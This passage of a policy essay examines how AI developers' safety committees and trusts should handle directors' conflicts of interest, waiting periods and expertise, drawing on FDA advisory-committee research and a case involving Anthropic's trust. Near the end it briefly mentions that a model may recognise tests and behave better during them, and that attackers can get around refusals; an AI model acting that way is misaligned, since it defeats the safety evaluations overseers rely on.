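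The form of the payment affects the director's incentives:

- **Shares in the company** would replace a reason to favour the rival with a reason to favour the company.
- **A promise to make up for lost gains** would recreate the original tie, because the director would again receive more money when the rival's shares rose.
- **Instalments** would give managers something to withhold if the director opposed them.
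- **A fixed cash sum**, paid in full before the director's first meeting and never repayable, would leave nothing that depended on a later vote.

The fixed sum would not give a director a continuing financial incentive, but it might make them feel grateful to the company, and it would count under Nasdaq's rule. A payment large enough to cover this tax bill would therefore create a new tie to the company. A donor with no stake in any AI developer would be a better source of the money, if the board could find one. Otherwise, the board might do better to choose a candidate with fewer shares to sell.

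### Separate boards

A company can also give the expert a seat on a body that oversees safety but does not run the business, as OpenAI did by keeping Kolter off its commercial board. This frees the expert from duties to stockholders and lets the company withhold commercial plans that would be valuable to a rival.

Separation has no effect on an expert's shares, grants or family ties. It also takes away the expert's vote on the company's budget and senior appointments, which affect how much safety work gets done. And the company can't withhold all commercial information, because a director who reviews a model before its release will learn roughly when the company wants to release it.

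### Exclusion and the FDA's waivers

Excluding a candidate who has a conflict of interest keeps the conflict from influencing any vote, but the board loses all of that candidate's expertise. The FDA generally excludes people with conflicts but makes exceptions for experts it needs.

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the current process. The law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or child. The FDA can waive the ban if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. It must normally publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

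For example, in January 2025 the FDA let a committee member who owned shares in two competing firms take part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain. The shares were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. This was the only waiver for a financial conflict at 17 meetings, held from 2018 to 2025, of the committees that review opioids. The FDA issued 496 invitations to those meetings, and conflicts led to 15 recusals.

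In the early 2000s, according to Lurie and colleagues, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company. A developer could use similar limits, which would exclude the engineer until the OpenAI shares were sold, but not the professor, whose index fund contained $48,000 of Alphabet stock.

Congress tightened the rules in 2007 after public criticism of advisers' industry ties. The law, published by the US Government Publishing Office, allowed waivers only where a committee needed "essential expertise" and capped the share of members who could receive one. The cap started at 95% of the 2007 rate in fiscal year 2008 and fell each year, to 75% in 2012. If 20% of members had received waivers in 2007, for example, the cap would have been 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

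While the FDA was tightening its conflict rules, about 30% of its more than 600 committee seats were empty (Pink Sheet, *Advisory Committee Vacancies Remain High As FDA Revs Up Search*). The vacancy rate was 24% in fiscal 2012 (Pink Sheet, *Conflict of Interest Reform*). By the end of fiscal 2013, after Congress had lifted the cap, it had fallen to a record low of 14% (Pink Sheet, *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*).

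The timing suggests that the cap made seats harder to fill, but later figures show that other causes can matter more. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* gives a vacancy rate of 28% for 2024, twice the 2013 figure, even though the cap had ended. Of 762 people the agency contacted about attending meetings that year, 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts and 264 for other reasons. Many of the 762 were already committee members whose interests the FDA had checked, so the figures understate how many experts have disqualifying conflicts. An earlier report, GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees*, found that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth and might have reduced the shortage by searching more widely.

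Ackerley and colleagues, working under contract to the FDA, compared the expertise of 124 committee members using an index based on publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31. The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 members who had waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates with suitable records, but judged that many of them would need waivers too. They did not ask whether any of the 70 would serve, and their index measured general distinction rather than knowledge of a particular drug.

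Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic because 7 of 16 committees had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. They took this as a sign that determined recruiters could build committees largely free of conflicts. Some medical specialties have many more experts than AI safety does, so a developer may have less success.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) examined what happened when Congress restricted conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA committees. Average expertise on the committees fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval, which Cooper and Golec note was unintended. Other things at the FDA also changed after 2007, so the law may not explain the whole effect. If the same happened at an AI developer, replacing conflicted experts with independent people who knew less could lead to more releases.

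### Whether members with ties vote differently

Lurie and colleagues could compare votes at 76 of the meetings they studied, and they recalculated the results without members with ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed. Members with any such tie were 10% more likely than others to vote for the drug.

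Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, while ties to its maker had no statistically significant effect. But the data on ties to the maker came from only 11 meetings, too few to detect a moderate bias. The researchers suggested that people with any industry ties might be friendlier to drug companies in general. If the same is true in AI, a director with shares in a rival might be too willing to approve the company's releases.

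Financial ties can matter more in a close vote. At a 2005 meeting, outside the period Lurie and colleagues studied, a committee considered whether three painkillers (COX-2 inhibitors) should stay on the market despite their risks. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the votes of advisers with ties, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

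A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), distinguished between ties to one company and ties to several. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to its maker as for members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of supporting a drug, a member tied only to its maker would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would mean a chance of about 83%.

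*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a 2014 research summary in The Milbank Quarterly, reports that committee members with financial ties to both the maker of a product and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. It also reports no detectable bias among members with ties only to competitors.

An expert who advises several AI developers may therefore be less biased than one who advises a single company. But companies may choose advisers who already like their products, in which case the tie would not have caused the favourable votes.

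Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that members with ties may make better decisions. Such members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA's final approval of a drug. The FDA's decision is an imperfect test, because the agency considers the committee's advice before deciding and can make mistakes. The institute that published the study also had a Pfizer lawyer among its overseers. In their 2019 paper, the same two researchers found a weak link between ties and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a link between ties and votes against approval using a broader one.

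*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence linking financial ties to committee members' votes. The link was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Those with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Screening may partly explain the difference, because the FDA screens committee members but has little control over who speaks.

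### What applies to a company board

The FDA's practice of publishing a reason for each waiver would work well at an AI developer. A board could exclude people with certain ties by default and make exceptions only in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a similar approach in US medical schools, where a "rebuttable presumption" bars researchers with financial ties unless the benefits of the research outweigh the risks.

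The evidence on voting applies less directly to company directors. In the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, a typical committee had about 13 voters. One biased member of a three-person safety committee would have far more influence. The financial interests were also much smaller than a director's might be. Among the members with waivers whom Ackerley and colleagues examined, the median interest was worth $14,500. Finding little bias at that level is almost no evidence of how a director with $3 million of a rival's shares would vote.

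FDA committees also only advise. The agency's own scientists review each drug, and its officials make the final decision. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, those officials agreed with the committees in most cases from 2010 to 2021 and tended to favor approval when they disagreed. The FDA therefore has a second check on a biased vote, while an AI developer's board may be the last check on a release.

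Advisers are easier to bypass than directors, however. FDA leaders have said they want to stop asking outside experts to vote on individual drugs, according to American Action Forum's *Federal advisory committees health expertise at risk public trust in decline*. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills complains that the agency has instead used panels its leaders handpicked. A chief executive who dislikes a director's questions can't replace the board as easily, so it is more important to check a director's ties before the appointment.

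Recusal is also simpler at the FDA than on a safety committee. An FDA meeting usually concerns a named drug, so staff can list the affected companies beforehand. A safety committee's work is continuous, so a director who helped choose the tests in March has already influenced the release decision in June.

Finally, an AI developer could easily repeat a gap in the FDA's rules. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has given less attention to committee members who belong to advocacy groups funded by drug companies. A developer's rules should cover the income of a candidate's employer as well as the candidate's own.

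### Which remedy fits which tie

These recommendations are for a safety committee of two to five members. "Exclude" means exclude by default, but a written exception is possible where the law allows it.

| Tie | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Director or officer of a large competitor | Exclude unless they resign | Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids holding both posts |
| Staff job at a rival | Exclude unless they resign | Recusal would cover most release decisions |
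| Large shareholding in a rival | Sell before the first vote; exclude if a sale is impossible | A blind trust would not hide the holding, and recusal would remove the expert too often |
| Small holding through an index fund | Disclose | Even a large price fall would cost the director little |
| Large shareholding in the company itself | Sell most of it, and take board fees in cash | A delay could cost the director more than several years' fees |
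| Contract to test the company's models | End the contract, or exclude | The director would judge work by their own staff |
| Advisory work for several developers | Disclose, and end any work that overlaps with the committee's | FDA members with ties to several companies showed no detectable bias, but confidential information could still leak |
| Main research grant from a funder with a stake | Replace the grant, or secure it for the whole term | The funder could otherwise punish a vote by not renewing it |
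| Minor grant from such a funder | Disclose, and recuse from matters involving the funder | Losing the grant would not threaten the director's work |
| Spouse or partner in a senior job at a rival | Exclude | The director cannot remove the tie by selling their own shares |
| Duty to keep a former employer's secrets | Ask for a release from it; otherwise recuse where the secrets are relevant | Selling shares does not end the duty |
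| Past job at a rival, with no shares left | Disclose, and consider a waiting period | Loyalties may fade with time |
| Duty to the company's stockholders | Seat the expert on a separate safety board | The duty comes with the commercial seat, so no change to the expert's finances would remove it |

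## Setting a waiting period before and after service

Loyalty to a former employer may fade with time, so a board can ask a safety expert to wait before joining. About a year is reasonable for someone who has left a rival developer and sold their shares in it. A director who wants a job at the company they oversee should wait about two years after leaving the board. The wait after service can be longer because the board no longer needs the director's knowledge to be current.

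### Cooling-off periods and look-backs

A cooling-off period is a required wait between two roles that might conflict. A wait before board service allows time for the expert to lose touch with former colleagues and for the former employer's secrets to lose their value.

A waiting period after service is meant to change how directors behave while they are still on the board. If the company cannot hire a director until two years after they leave, a job there is more distant and less certain, so the director has less to gain from voting to please the company.

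A director who falls within a look-back period can still serve on the board, but the company cannot call them independent. Under Nasdaq's three-year look-back, someone who left Anthropic's staff in January 2026 could have joined its board in February, but the board could not describe them as independent until January 2029. The look-back would not apply to someone who had just left a rival developer.

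### Existing periods and the reasons for them

| Rule | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange independence tests | 3 years | A former employee cannot count as independent |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | 5 years after employment, 3 after a material business relationship | The board must explain itself if it still calls the director independent |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | 1 year | An audit firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief recently worked on that audit for the firm |
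| US law on senior federal officials | 1 year, or 2 for the most senior | They may take a job but may not lobby their former agency |
| US law on senior bank examiners | 1 year | They may not take pay from a bank they examined |
| UK rules for cabinet ministers and the most senior civil servants | Normally at least 3 months, with a 2-year lobbying ban | They must wait before taking outside work |

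None of these periods is based on a measurement of how fast loyalty fades. The New York Stock Exchange proposed a five-year look-back in 2002 and reduced it to three after critics said five was too long. The UK Code's longer period for employees is easy to defend, since former employees may have close friends at the company and may have to review decisions they helped make. The Code also treats more than nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent, because ties to a company can grow during service.

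The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, covers auditors who go to work for their clients. An auditor who expects a job at a client might be lenient about its accounts, and one who has just moved there knows how the audit team works. If an auditor moves before the waiting period ends, the act bars the audit firm from doing the client's audit but leaves the individual free to take the job.

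The rule for bank examiners is a closer model for an AI company's board than the lobbying bans are. An examiner judges whether a bank is safe, as a safety director judges whether a model is safe, and the law bars the examiner from working for that bank while leaving most other jobs open. The lobbying bans protect agencies from the influence of people who used to work there. They would do little for an AI company's board, where the main worry is that a director wants a job at the company.

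### Whether waiting rules change behaviour

*Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, provides the most direct evidence on US officials. The one-year lobbying ban applies to officials whose salary passes a threshold, so the researchers looked for people who stayed just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, they estimated that 32% of regulators held their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up about 5% of their potential earnings. Even a one-year restriction therefore matters to people who expect to work in industry, and it can discourage people from taking the senior posts that carry it.

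Whether the hope of a job makes people lenient depends on what the future employer wants. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who left for firms that defended such cases had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps because being tough in court showed employers their skill. The study also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

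A safety director's position is more like a patent examiner's, because the company asking for approval may also be a future employer. A director who hopes to work for a testing institute or a university might instead gain from a reputation for rigour. This is a reason to restrict directors from taking jobs at the company but leave most other careers open.

Waiting periods before service have less evidence to support them, and some evidence counts against them. Naiker and Sharma (2009), in *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that US companies with a former audit-firm partner on their audit committee reported fewer weaknesses in their financial controls, even when the partner's old firm still audited the company. The exchanges' three-year rule is based on the assumption that such a tie weakens oversight, but here the partner's expertise seems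 to have mattered more. Alternatively, better-run companies may be more likely to recruit former audit partners, which would produce the same pattern even if their expertise had no effect.

### How long an expert should wait before joining

A waiting period weakens an expert's loyalty to a former employer, but it also makes the expert's knowledge less current. Suppose that knowledge of current models and tests loses half its value every two years, and that loyalty halves every three. After a three-year wait, the expert would keep 0.5^(3/2), or 35%, of the value of that knowledge and 0.5^(3/3), or 50%, of the loyalty, so the wait would reduce useful knowledge more than loyalty.

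General judgment probably lasts longer. It includes knowing how a test can mislead, when to distrust a confident summary and which questions managers tend to avoid. If it halves every six years, 71% remains after a three-year wait.

| What remains after a wait | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of current models and tests (halves every 2 years) | 71% | 50% | 35% | 18% |
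| General judgment (halves every 6 years) | 89% | 79% | 71% | 56% |
| Loyalty to the former employer (halves every 3 years) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Number of unsold shares in the former employer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three half-lives are assumptions. The last row requires no such assumption, because a candidate who keeps 50,000 shares for five years still has all of them, and their price may have risen. The waiting period should therefore start only when the candidate has sold the shares.

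To compare waiting periods, a board also has to decide how much harm a tie to a rival does. Suppose an expert's loyalty to the rival would cancel 60% of the value of their expertise on the day they leave it. For a seat that mainly needs general judgment, the expert's net value to the board is 40 points out of 100 with no wait, 41 after one year, 42 after two and 41 after three, so the length hardly matters. If loyalty on that first day would cancel 80%, the net value rises from 20 points with no wait to 26 after one year and 31 after three, which makes a longer wait easier to justify.

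The result is very different for a seat that mainly needs knowledge of current models. At 60%, the net value falls from 40 points to 23 after one year and 5 after three. Changing the 60% does not make waiting worthwhile, because as long as knowledge fades faster than loyalty, anyone worth appointing after a wait would have been worth more if appointed immediately.

The two-year half-life of technical knowledge describes someone who spends the waiting period away from frontier models, so it doesn't necessarily rule out a wait for technical specialists. An expert who spends that time at a government testing institute, or in a university group with access to new models, keeps learning. Paul Christiano did safety research and government work during most of the five years between leaving OpenAI and joining its foundation's board. Without that work, he would have kept, by this calculation, 18%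 of the technical knowledge he had when he left.

A year is therefore a sensible default if the candidate can spend it on safety work outside the developers. Many of the rival's release dates and unpublished test results should also lose their commercial value in that time, a benefit the calculation omits, though the duty to keep them secret may last longer. If the candidate would have to spend the year away from the field, or the committee has no other expert, the board could grant a written exception to shorten the wait once the candidate has sold the shares.

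Better evidence could replace the assumed half-lives:

- **Knowledge.** Researchers could plant errors in a realistic risk report and give it to people who left frontier developers at different times. If those who left two years ago found half as many errors as current staff with similar experience, the two-year half-life would be about right.
- **Loyalty.** Researchers could give former employees identical reports, naming their old employer on some copies and a different developer on others. The difference in their recommendations would measure the bias, and comparing people who left in different years would show how fast it faded.

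Loyalty may not fade gradually. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed down. The study measured the commercial value of a connection, not loyalty, but it suggests that a tie can depend more on who is still in their job than on how many years have passed. A recruiter should ask which of the candidate's friends and former managers still work at the rival.

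Technical knowledge might also go out of date faster than the table assumes. If Christiano is right that AI systems could soon make years of algorithmic progress in months, the half-life of this knowledge might fall to one year or less. With a one-year half-life, only 12.5% of an expert's technical knowledge would still be current after a three-year wait.

### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

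Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to the company's management shows what can happen without an effective waiting period after service. He was a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, when he joined the trust on 21 January 2026. Anthropic said then that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

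On 4 August, about six and a half months after his appointment, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. He answers to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and his job includes managing relations with the US government and other countries, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Trustees serve one-year terms, so he left partway through his first.

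No waiting rule is publicly known to have applied. Nasdaq's look-back covers directors of listed companies, and Anthropic had not yet listed its shares. The laws on departing officials cover government posts. The trust's own agreement could have set a waiting period, but loops noted in October that the agreement was not public and might contain further rules about trustees. Any waiting period it set must have been short, or someone must have waived it. Anyone assessing the trust now should check whether Anthropic has since published the agreement with its stock market filings.

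Anthropic said that Cuéllar had stepped down to join the company and that the trust would choose a successor under its normal process. Its announcement did not mention a waiting period, when job talks began or any recusal during them. A spokesperson told Dastin that the company had chosen a consensus builder with broad government experience and AI expertise. The company declined to make Cuéllar available for an interview.

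It matters when Cuéllar and Anthropic first discussed the job, because trustees choose both directors and new trustees. The trust appointed Ben Bernanke on 9 July, less than four weeks before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's job. If the talks had already started, Cuéllar should have stayed out of that decision, because he would have been helping to choose an overseer of his future employer. Public information doesn't show whether they had started. One of the trust's seats on the company's board had also been empty since May, and the same concern would apply to any discussion of filling it.

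Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it set up the trust to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". A ban on owning shares applies only while someone is a trustee. Executives at AI companies normally receive shares as part of their pay, so a trustee who expects to become an executive can have a financial interest in the company before owning any shares.

The case for appointing Cuéllar is reasonable, but Anthropic could have had most of the same advantages by hiring him later, or by hiring someone with similar experience who had not been a trustee. He had spent his career in law, government and international affairs, which suits the job, and he co-led a study that influenced California's law on frontier AI developers. A company may also benefit from an executive who has already thought about its public mission from the outside.

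A waiting period before service might have affected him too. A biography from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists him as a trustee of Anthropic's trust and, at the same time, a board member of Inflection AI, which Reid Hoffman co-founded. It also lists LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI systems. Inflection has moved towards selling AI to businesses and is much smaller than Anthropic, so the two may compete only slightly. Still, a strict rule against recent directors of other AI companies would have kept him off the trust in January unless the trustees made an exception.

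Public criticism has mostly concerned the trust's secrecy, and no prominent critic appears to have attacked the move itself. For an outside opinion, Dastin's report quoted Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass and a friend of Cuéllar, who praised Cuéllar as open-minded. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said its terms had not been disclosed. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust elects directors. Publishing them would at least show whether the trust has a waiting rule and who can waive it.

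### A rule for leaving the board

A two-year ban on working for the company would be appropriate for both directors and trustees. One year, the period for bank examiners, is short enough for a company to promise a job now and keep it open. Over two years the company's plans and managers are more likely to change, so such a promise is less reliable. The ban should also cover consulting contracts and gifts of shares, since either could replace a salary.

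The company should also require directors to report any job talks immediately and to stay out of decisions that affect the possible employer while the talks last. US law already requires federal officials to do this. Almost every board decision affects the company itself, so a director should resign before discussing a job there and then serve the waiting period.

Anthropic could add such a rule to its trust without abandoning the original design. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

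### Enforcing the rule in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California law voids almost every contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions on employees. Since 2024, California law has also declared such terms void wherever and whenever the person signed them, although a court in another state might disagree.

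A waiting period before service should cause little difficulty, because the board is setting a qualification for its own seats, and a candidate who does not want to wait can work elsewhere.

The safest way to limit moves from the board to the company is to restrict the company. Anthropic or OpenAI could adopt a bylaw against hiring anyone who has served as a director or trustee in the past two years. The company would not need to sue a former director, because it would not make the offer. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule similarly puts the burden on the audit firm. Only people outside management, such as the remaining trustees, should be able to waive the bylaw, and the company should publish every waiver with a reason. Lawyers would need to check the wording, since California courts have sometimes struck down agreements between companies not to hire particular people.

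A ban on joining a rival after service would probably be unenforceable. Withholding money already earned by a director who joins a rival would also be risky, because the California Supreme Court rejected a similar penalty in 1965, when a company stopped a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. The company can still enforce a properly drafted duty to keep its secrets.

### Pay during the wait and the loss of candidates

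Most experts would not need pay from the company during a waiting period, because they could work for a university, a charity or a government. Cuéllar, for example, had a post at Stanford to return to. Payment from the company before service would count towards Nasdaq's $120,000 limit, because the exception for board fees does not cover someone who has not yet joined the board.

Payment after service is less harmful if the company fixes the amount at the time of appointment and managers cannot withhold it. Paying a typical director's fee of $300,000 a year for two years would cost $600,000. This would not compensate the best-paid researchers, who could earn several times as much at a rival, but it could help someone whose only realistic alternative was a low-paid job.

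Long waits can also discourage people from serving at all. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, compared US states before and after they restricted lobbying by former legislators. In states with the restrictions, fewer new candidates ran for office and more elections went uncontested. Politicians differ from safety researchers, but both may accept a modestly paid public role partly because of what they can do afterwards.

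A two-year ban could deter candidates particularly strongly at Anthropic, where it would last twice as long as a trustee's one-year term. If the ban reduced the share of experts willing to serve from 25% to 20%, the middle estimate of the candidate pool would fall from 24 to 19. A ban covering the whole industry might halve the pool from 24 to 12, fewer than the 14 seats in the earlier example. The restriction should therefore cover only the company the director oversaw, and candidates should see its exact terms before they accept the seat.

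## Appointing directors without safety expertise

A safety committee can fill most of its seats with capable people from other fields, but at least one member should be able to judge technical evidence first-hand. Research on company boards suggests that outside directors help companies that are easy to understand but harm those that are hard to understand, and the dangers of an unreleased AI model are very hard for an outsider to understand. Training can help, but a part-time director might need years to learn enough to judge the evidence.

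### What experienced outsiders bring

People who have worked in drug development, nuclear power or aviation are used to demanding evidence before they approve something dangerous. Someone from aviation might ask to see the near misses. A drug company executive would probably ask how many versions of a safety test the staff ran and whether they set the pass mark beforehand, because drug regulators expect companies to define a trial's main measure of success in advance. The number of versions matters because if staff try five and report only the best result, a dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing any one version has a 41% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵).

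Anthropic has chosen people from outside the AI safety field, with Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell on its safety committee and Ben Bernanke and Chris Stubbs on its trust. Outsiders rarely depend on safety research grants, and they have not spent years defending one side of the field's disputes. They are also less likely than safety experts to share a professional background with the executives they oversee.

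A shared background can weaken oversight. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes a study by Hwang and Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. The study examined what directors and chief executives had in common, such as an academic discipline, an industry or military service. At companies with independent audit committees, chief executives received bonuses about $734,000 higher when at least one member had such ties to them. The average bonus was $2.6 million. A machine-learning researcher on an AI developer's board will often share both a discipline and an industry with its executives.

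People from outside AI safety are also much easier to find. S&P 500 companies have several thousand outside directors. If there were 4,000 and one in 50 had managed serious hazards, had no disqualifying tie to an AI developer and was willing to serve, boards would have 80 candidates from this group alone, compared with the middle estimate of 24 for safety experts.

### What outsiders may miss

A director who doesn't know that attackers can often get around a model's refusals may misjudge evidence that the model cannot help someone make a chemical weapon. Such a director may prefer a test in which the model refused all 500 dangerous requests, since 500 out of 500 looks conclusive. The evidence is much stronger if engineers trained the model to stop refusing and spent three weeks trying to improve its answers, and chemists still found the answers useless.

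Experience in another industry can even mislead a director. Someone used to drug trials may trust test results too much, because an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for it. A model can learn to behave this way without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet inspect a model well enough to rule it out.

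Independence does not make up for missing knowledge. Tung notes that 11 of the 14 directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, were independent. Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with extensive experience in banking and finance before its enormous losses on mortgages, and it later announced plans to add directors with that experience (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015, *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*).

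### When outside directors help and when they hurt

It is usually hard to tell whether directors affect a company's performance, because performance also affects who joins the board. A struggling company may add independent directors to reassure investors, for example. In a survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading many board studies as evidence about both how companies choose directors and what those directors do.

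New US rules gave researchers a way around this problem. Between 1999 and 2003, Congress and the stock exchanges required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and, in most cases, a majority of independent directors. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at companies that had to change their boards and at companies that already complied. A 2007 draft used records of 2,897 companies.

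The researchers used stock analysts' forecasts to estimate how costly it was for outsiders to learn about each company. They rated the cost as low if many analysts covered the company, agreed with one another and predicted its earnings accurately. On average, adding independent directors had no significant effect. But the average concealed opposite effects, which Tung reports for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

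| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest information costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value compared with the cost of replacing the company's assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The likely explanation is that independent directors are more willing to oppose managers, but this helps only if they know which decisions to oppose. A frontier developer's safety committee judges models that almost nobody outside the company has used, so its members have difficulty getting the information they need. A safety expert has less difficulty, because an expert learns more than a banker from the same risk report.

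That last step goes beyond the study, which measured how hard companies were to understand, not how much each director knew. Duchin and colleagues did test whether directors' financial expertise, academic posts, or work as executives or consultants elsewhere affected performance, and found no significant effect for any of them. But these categories don't show whether a director understood the company's own technology, so the result is weak evidence against appointing a safety expert.

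The measure of information costs has problems too. Tung points out that directors have access to far more information than analysts do, so how hard a company is for analysts to understand is only a rough guide to how hard it is for directors. The measure could also misclassify an AI developer. If many analysts forecast the developer's earnings accurately, it would count as easy to understand, even though their forecasts would not show whether its next model was dangerous.

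Later research suggests that companies can become easier to understand when their boards become more independent. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, studied 1,849 companies around the same rule changes. The typical increase of 18 percentage points in the proportion of independent directors reduced the information gap between insiders and investors by about 6%, as estimated from the prices at which traders bought and sold the shares. Managers also published forecasts more often, but the forecasts became less precise where managers were hard to remove.

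Some of the reform may also have been cosmetic. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) found that companies had reclassified some directors, and concluded that a chief executive can find ways to limit the changes that rules impose. A majority of independent directors therefore does not guarantee good information, so an outsider who joins a safety committee should agree in advance on which documents the committee will receive.

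### Why a chief executive might withhold information

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive who decides how much to tell the board. Directors who know more give better advice, which the chief executive likes. They are also more likely to overrule the chief executive, who values control. Adams and Ferreira assume that independent directors monitor more closely, so confiding in them is riskier.

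In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the chief executive values control of a decision at 100 points and better advice at 10, and benefits from the advice only if the board does not take over the decision. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 10%. The expected loss is 5 points and the expected gain from advice is 9 (0.9 × 10), so the chief executive shares the information. With a very independent board, sharing raises the chance from 20% to 45%. The expected loss is then 25 points and the gain only 5.5, so the chief executive withholds the information.

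Independent outsiders without safety knowledge may have particular trouble getting information from a chief executive, because they can offer little technical advice in return. But a chief executive also has less to fear from directors who can't tell which details are damaging. The model does not include safety expertise, so it can't show which effect is stronger. Adams and Ferreira also note that directors spend limited time at the company and may not know what information they need, which makes it difficult to punish a chief executive for withholding it.

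One remedy in the model is to appoint friendlier directors, but they would be a poor choice for a safety committee. Another is to separate advice from monitoring, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. OpenAI's decision to keep Zico Kolter off its commercial board is partly similar. A developer can also require testing staff to send their full results directly to the committee, so that the chief executive can't choose what it sees. An expert could use those results immediately, but a director without safety expertise would still have to learn how to interpret them.

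### What industry knowledge adds

Several studies have found that companies benefit from directors who know their industry. *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2012) used the job histories of independent directors at 1,528 companies from 2000 to 2009. Companies with at least one industry expert were worth 4.6% more, and those with more industry expertise on their boards tended to spend more on research and have more patents. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* examined how share prices responded to 688 appointments of outside directors and to the deaths of 200 directors. Prices rose more when a director with industry experience joined and fell more when one died, though the researchers couldn't rule out that this reflected better matches between companies and directors.

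In *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?* (2014), Dass, Kini and colleagues studied directors from suppliers' and customers' industries, because antitrust law prevents companies from taking directors from their competitors' boards. These directors raised company value and profitability, with much larger benefits where information was poor. For an AI developer, such directors would come from chip makers, cloud computing firms or large business customers. Dass and colleagues warn that these directors may have conflicts of interest or leak information to rivals. Each one also takes a seat that could have gone to someone with a different skill.

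Industry knowledge does not necessarily make a director stricter. Faleye and colleagues found that a chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance when the board had more industry experts. They suggest that such boards tolerate short-term failures to encourage innovation. Such tolerance may be good for a company developing a new product, but a safety committee should not be equally patient with a chief executive whose models keep failing safety tests.

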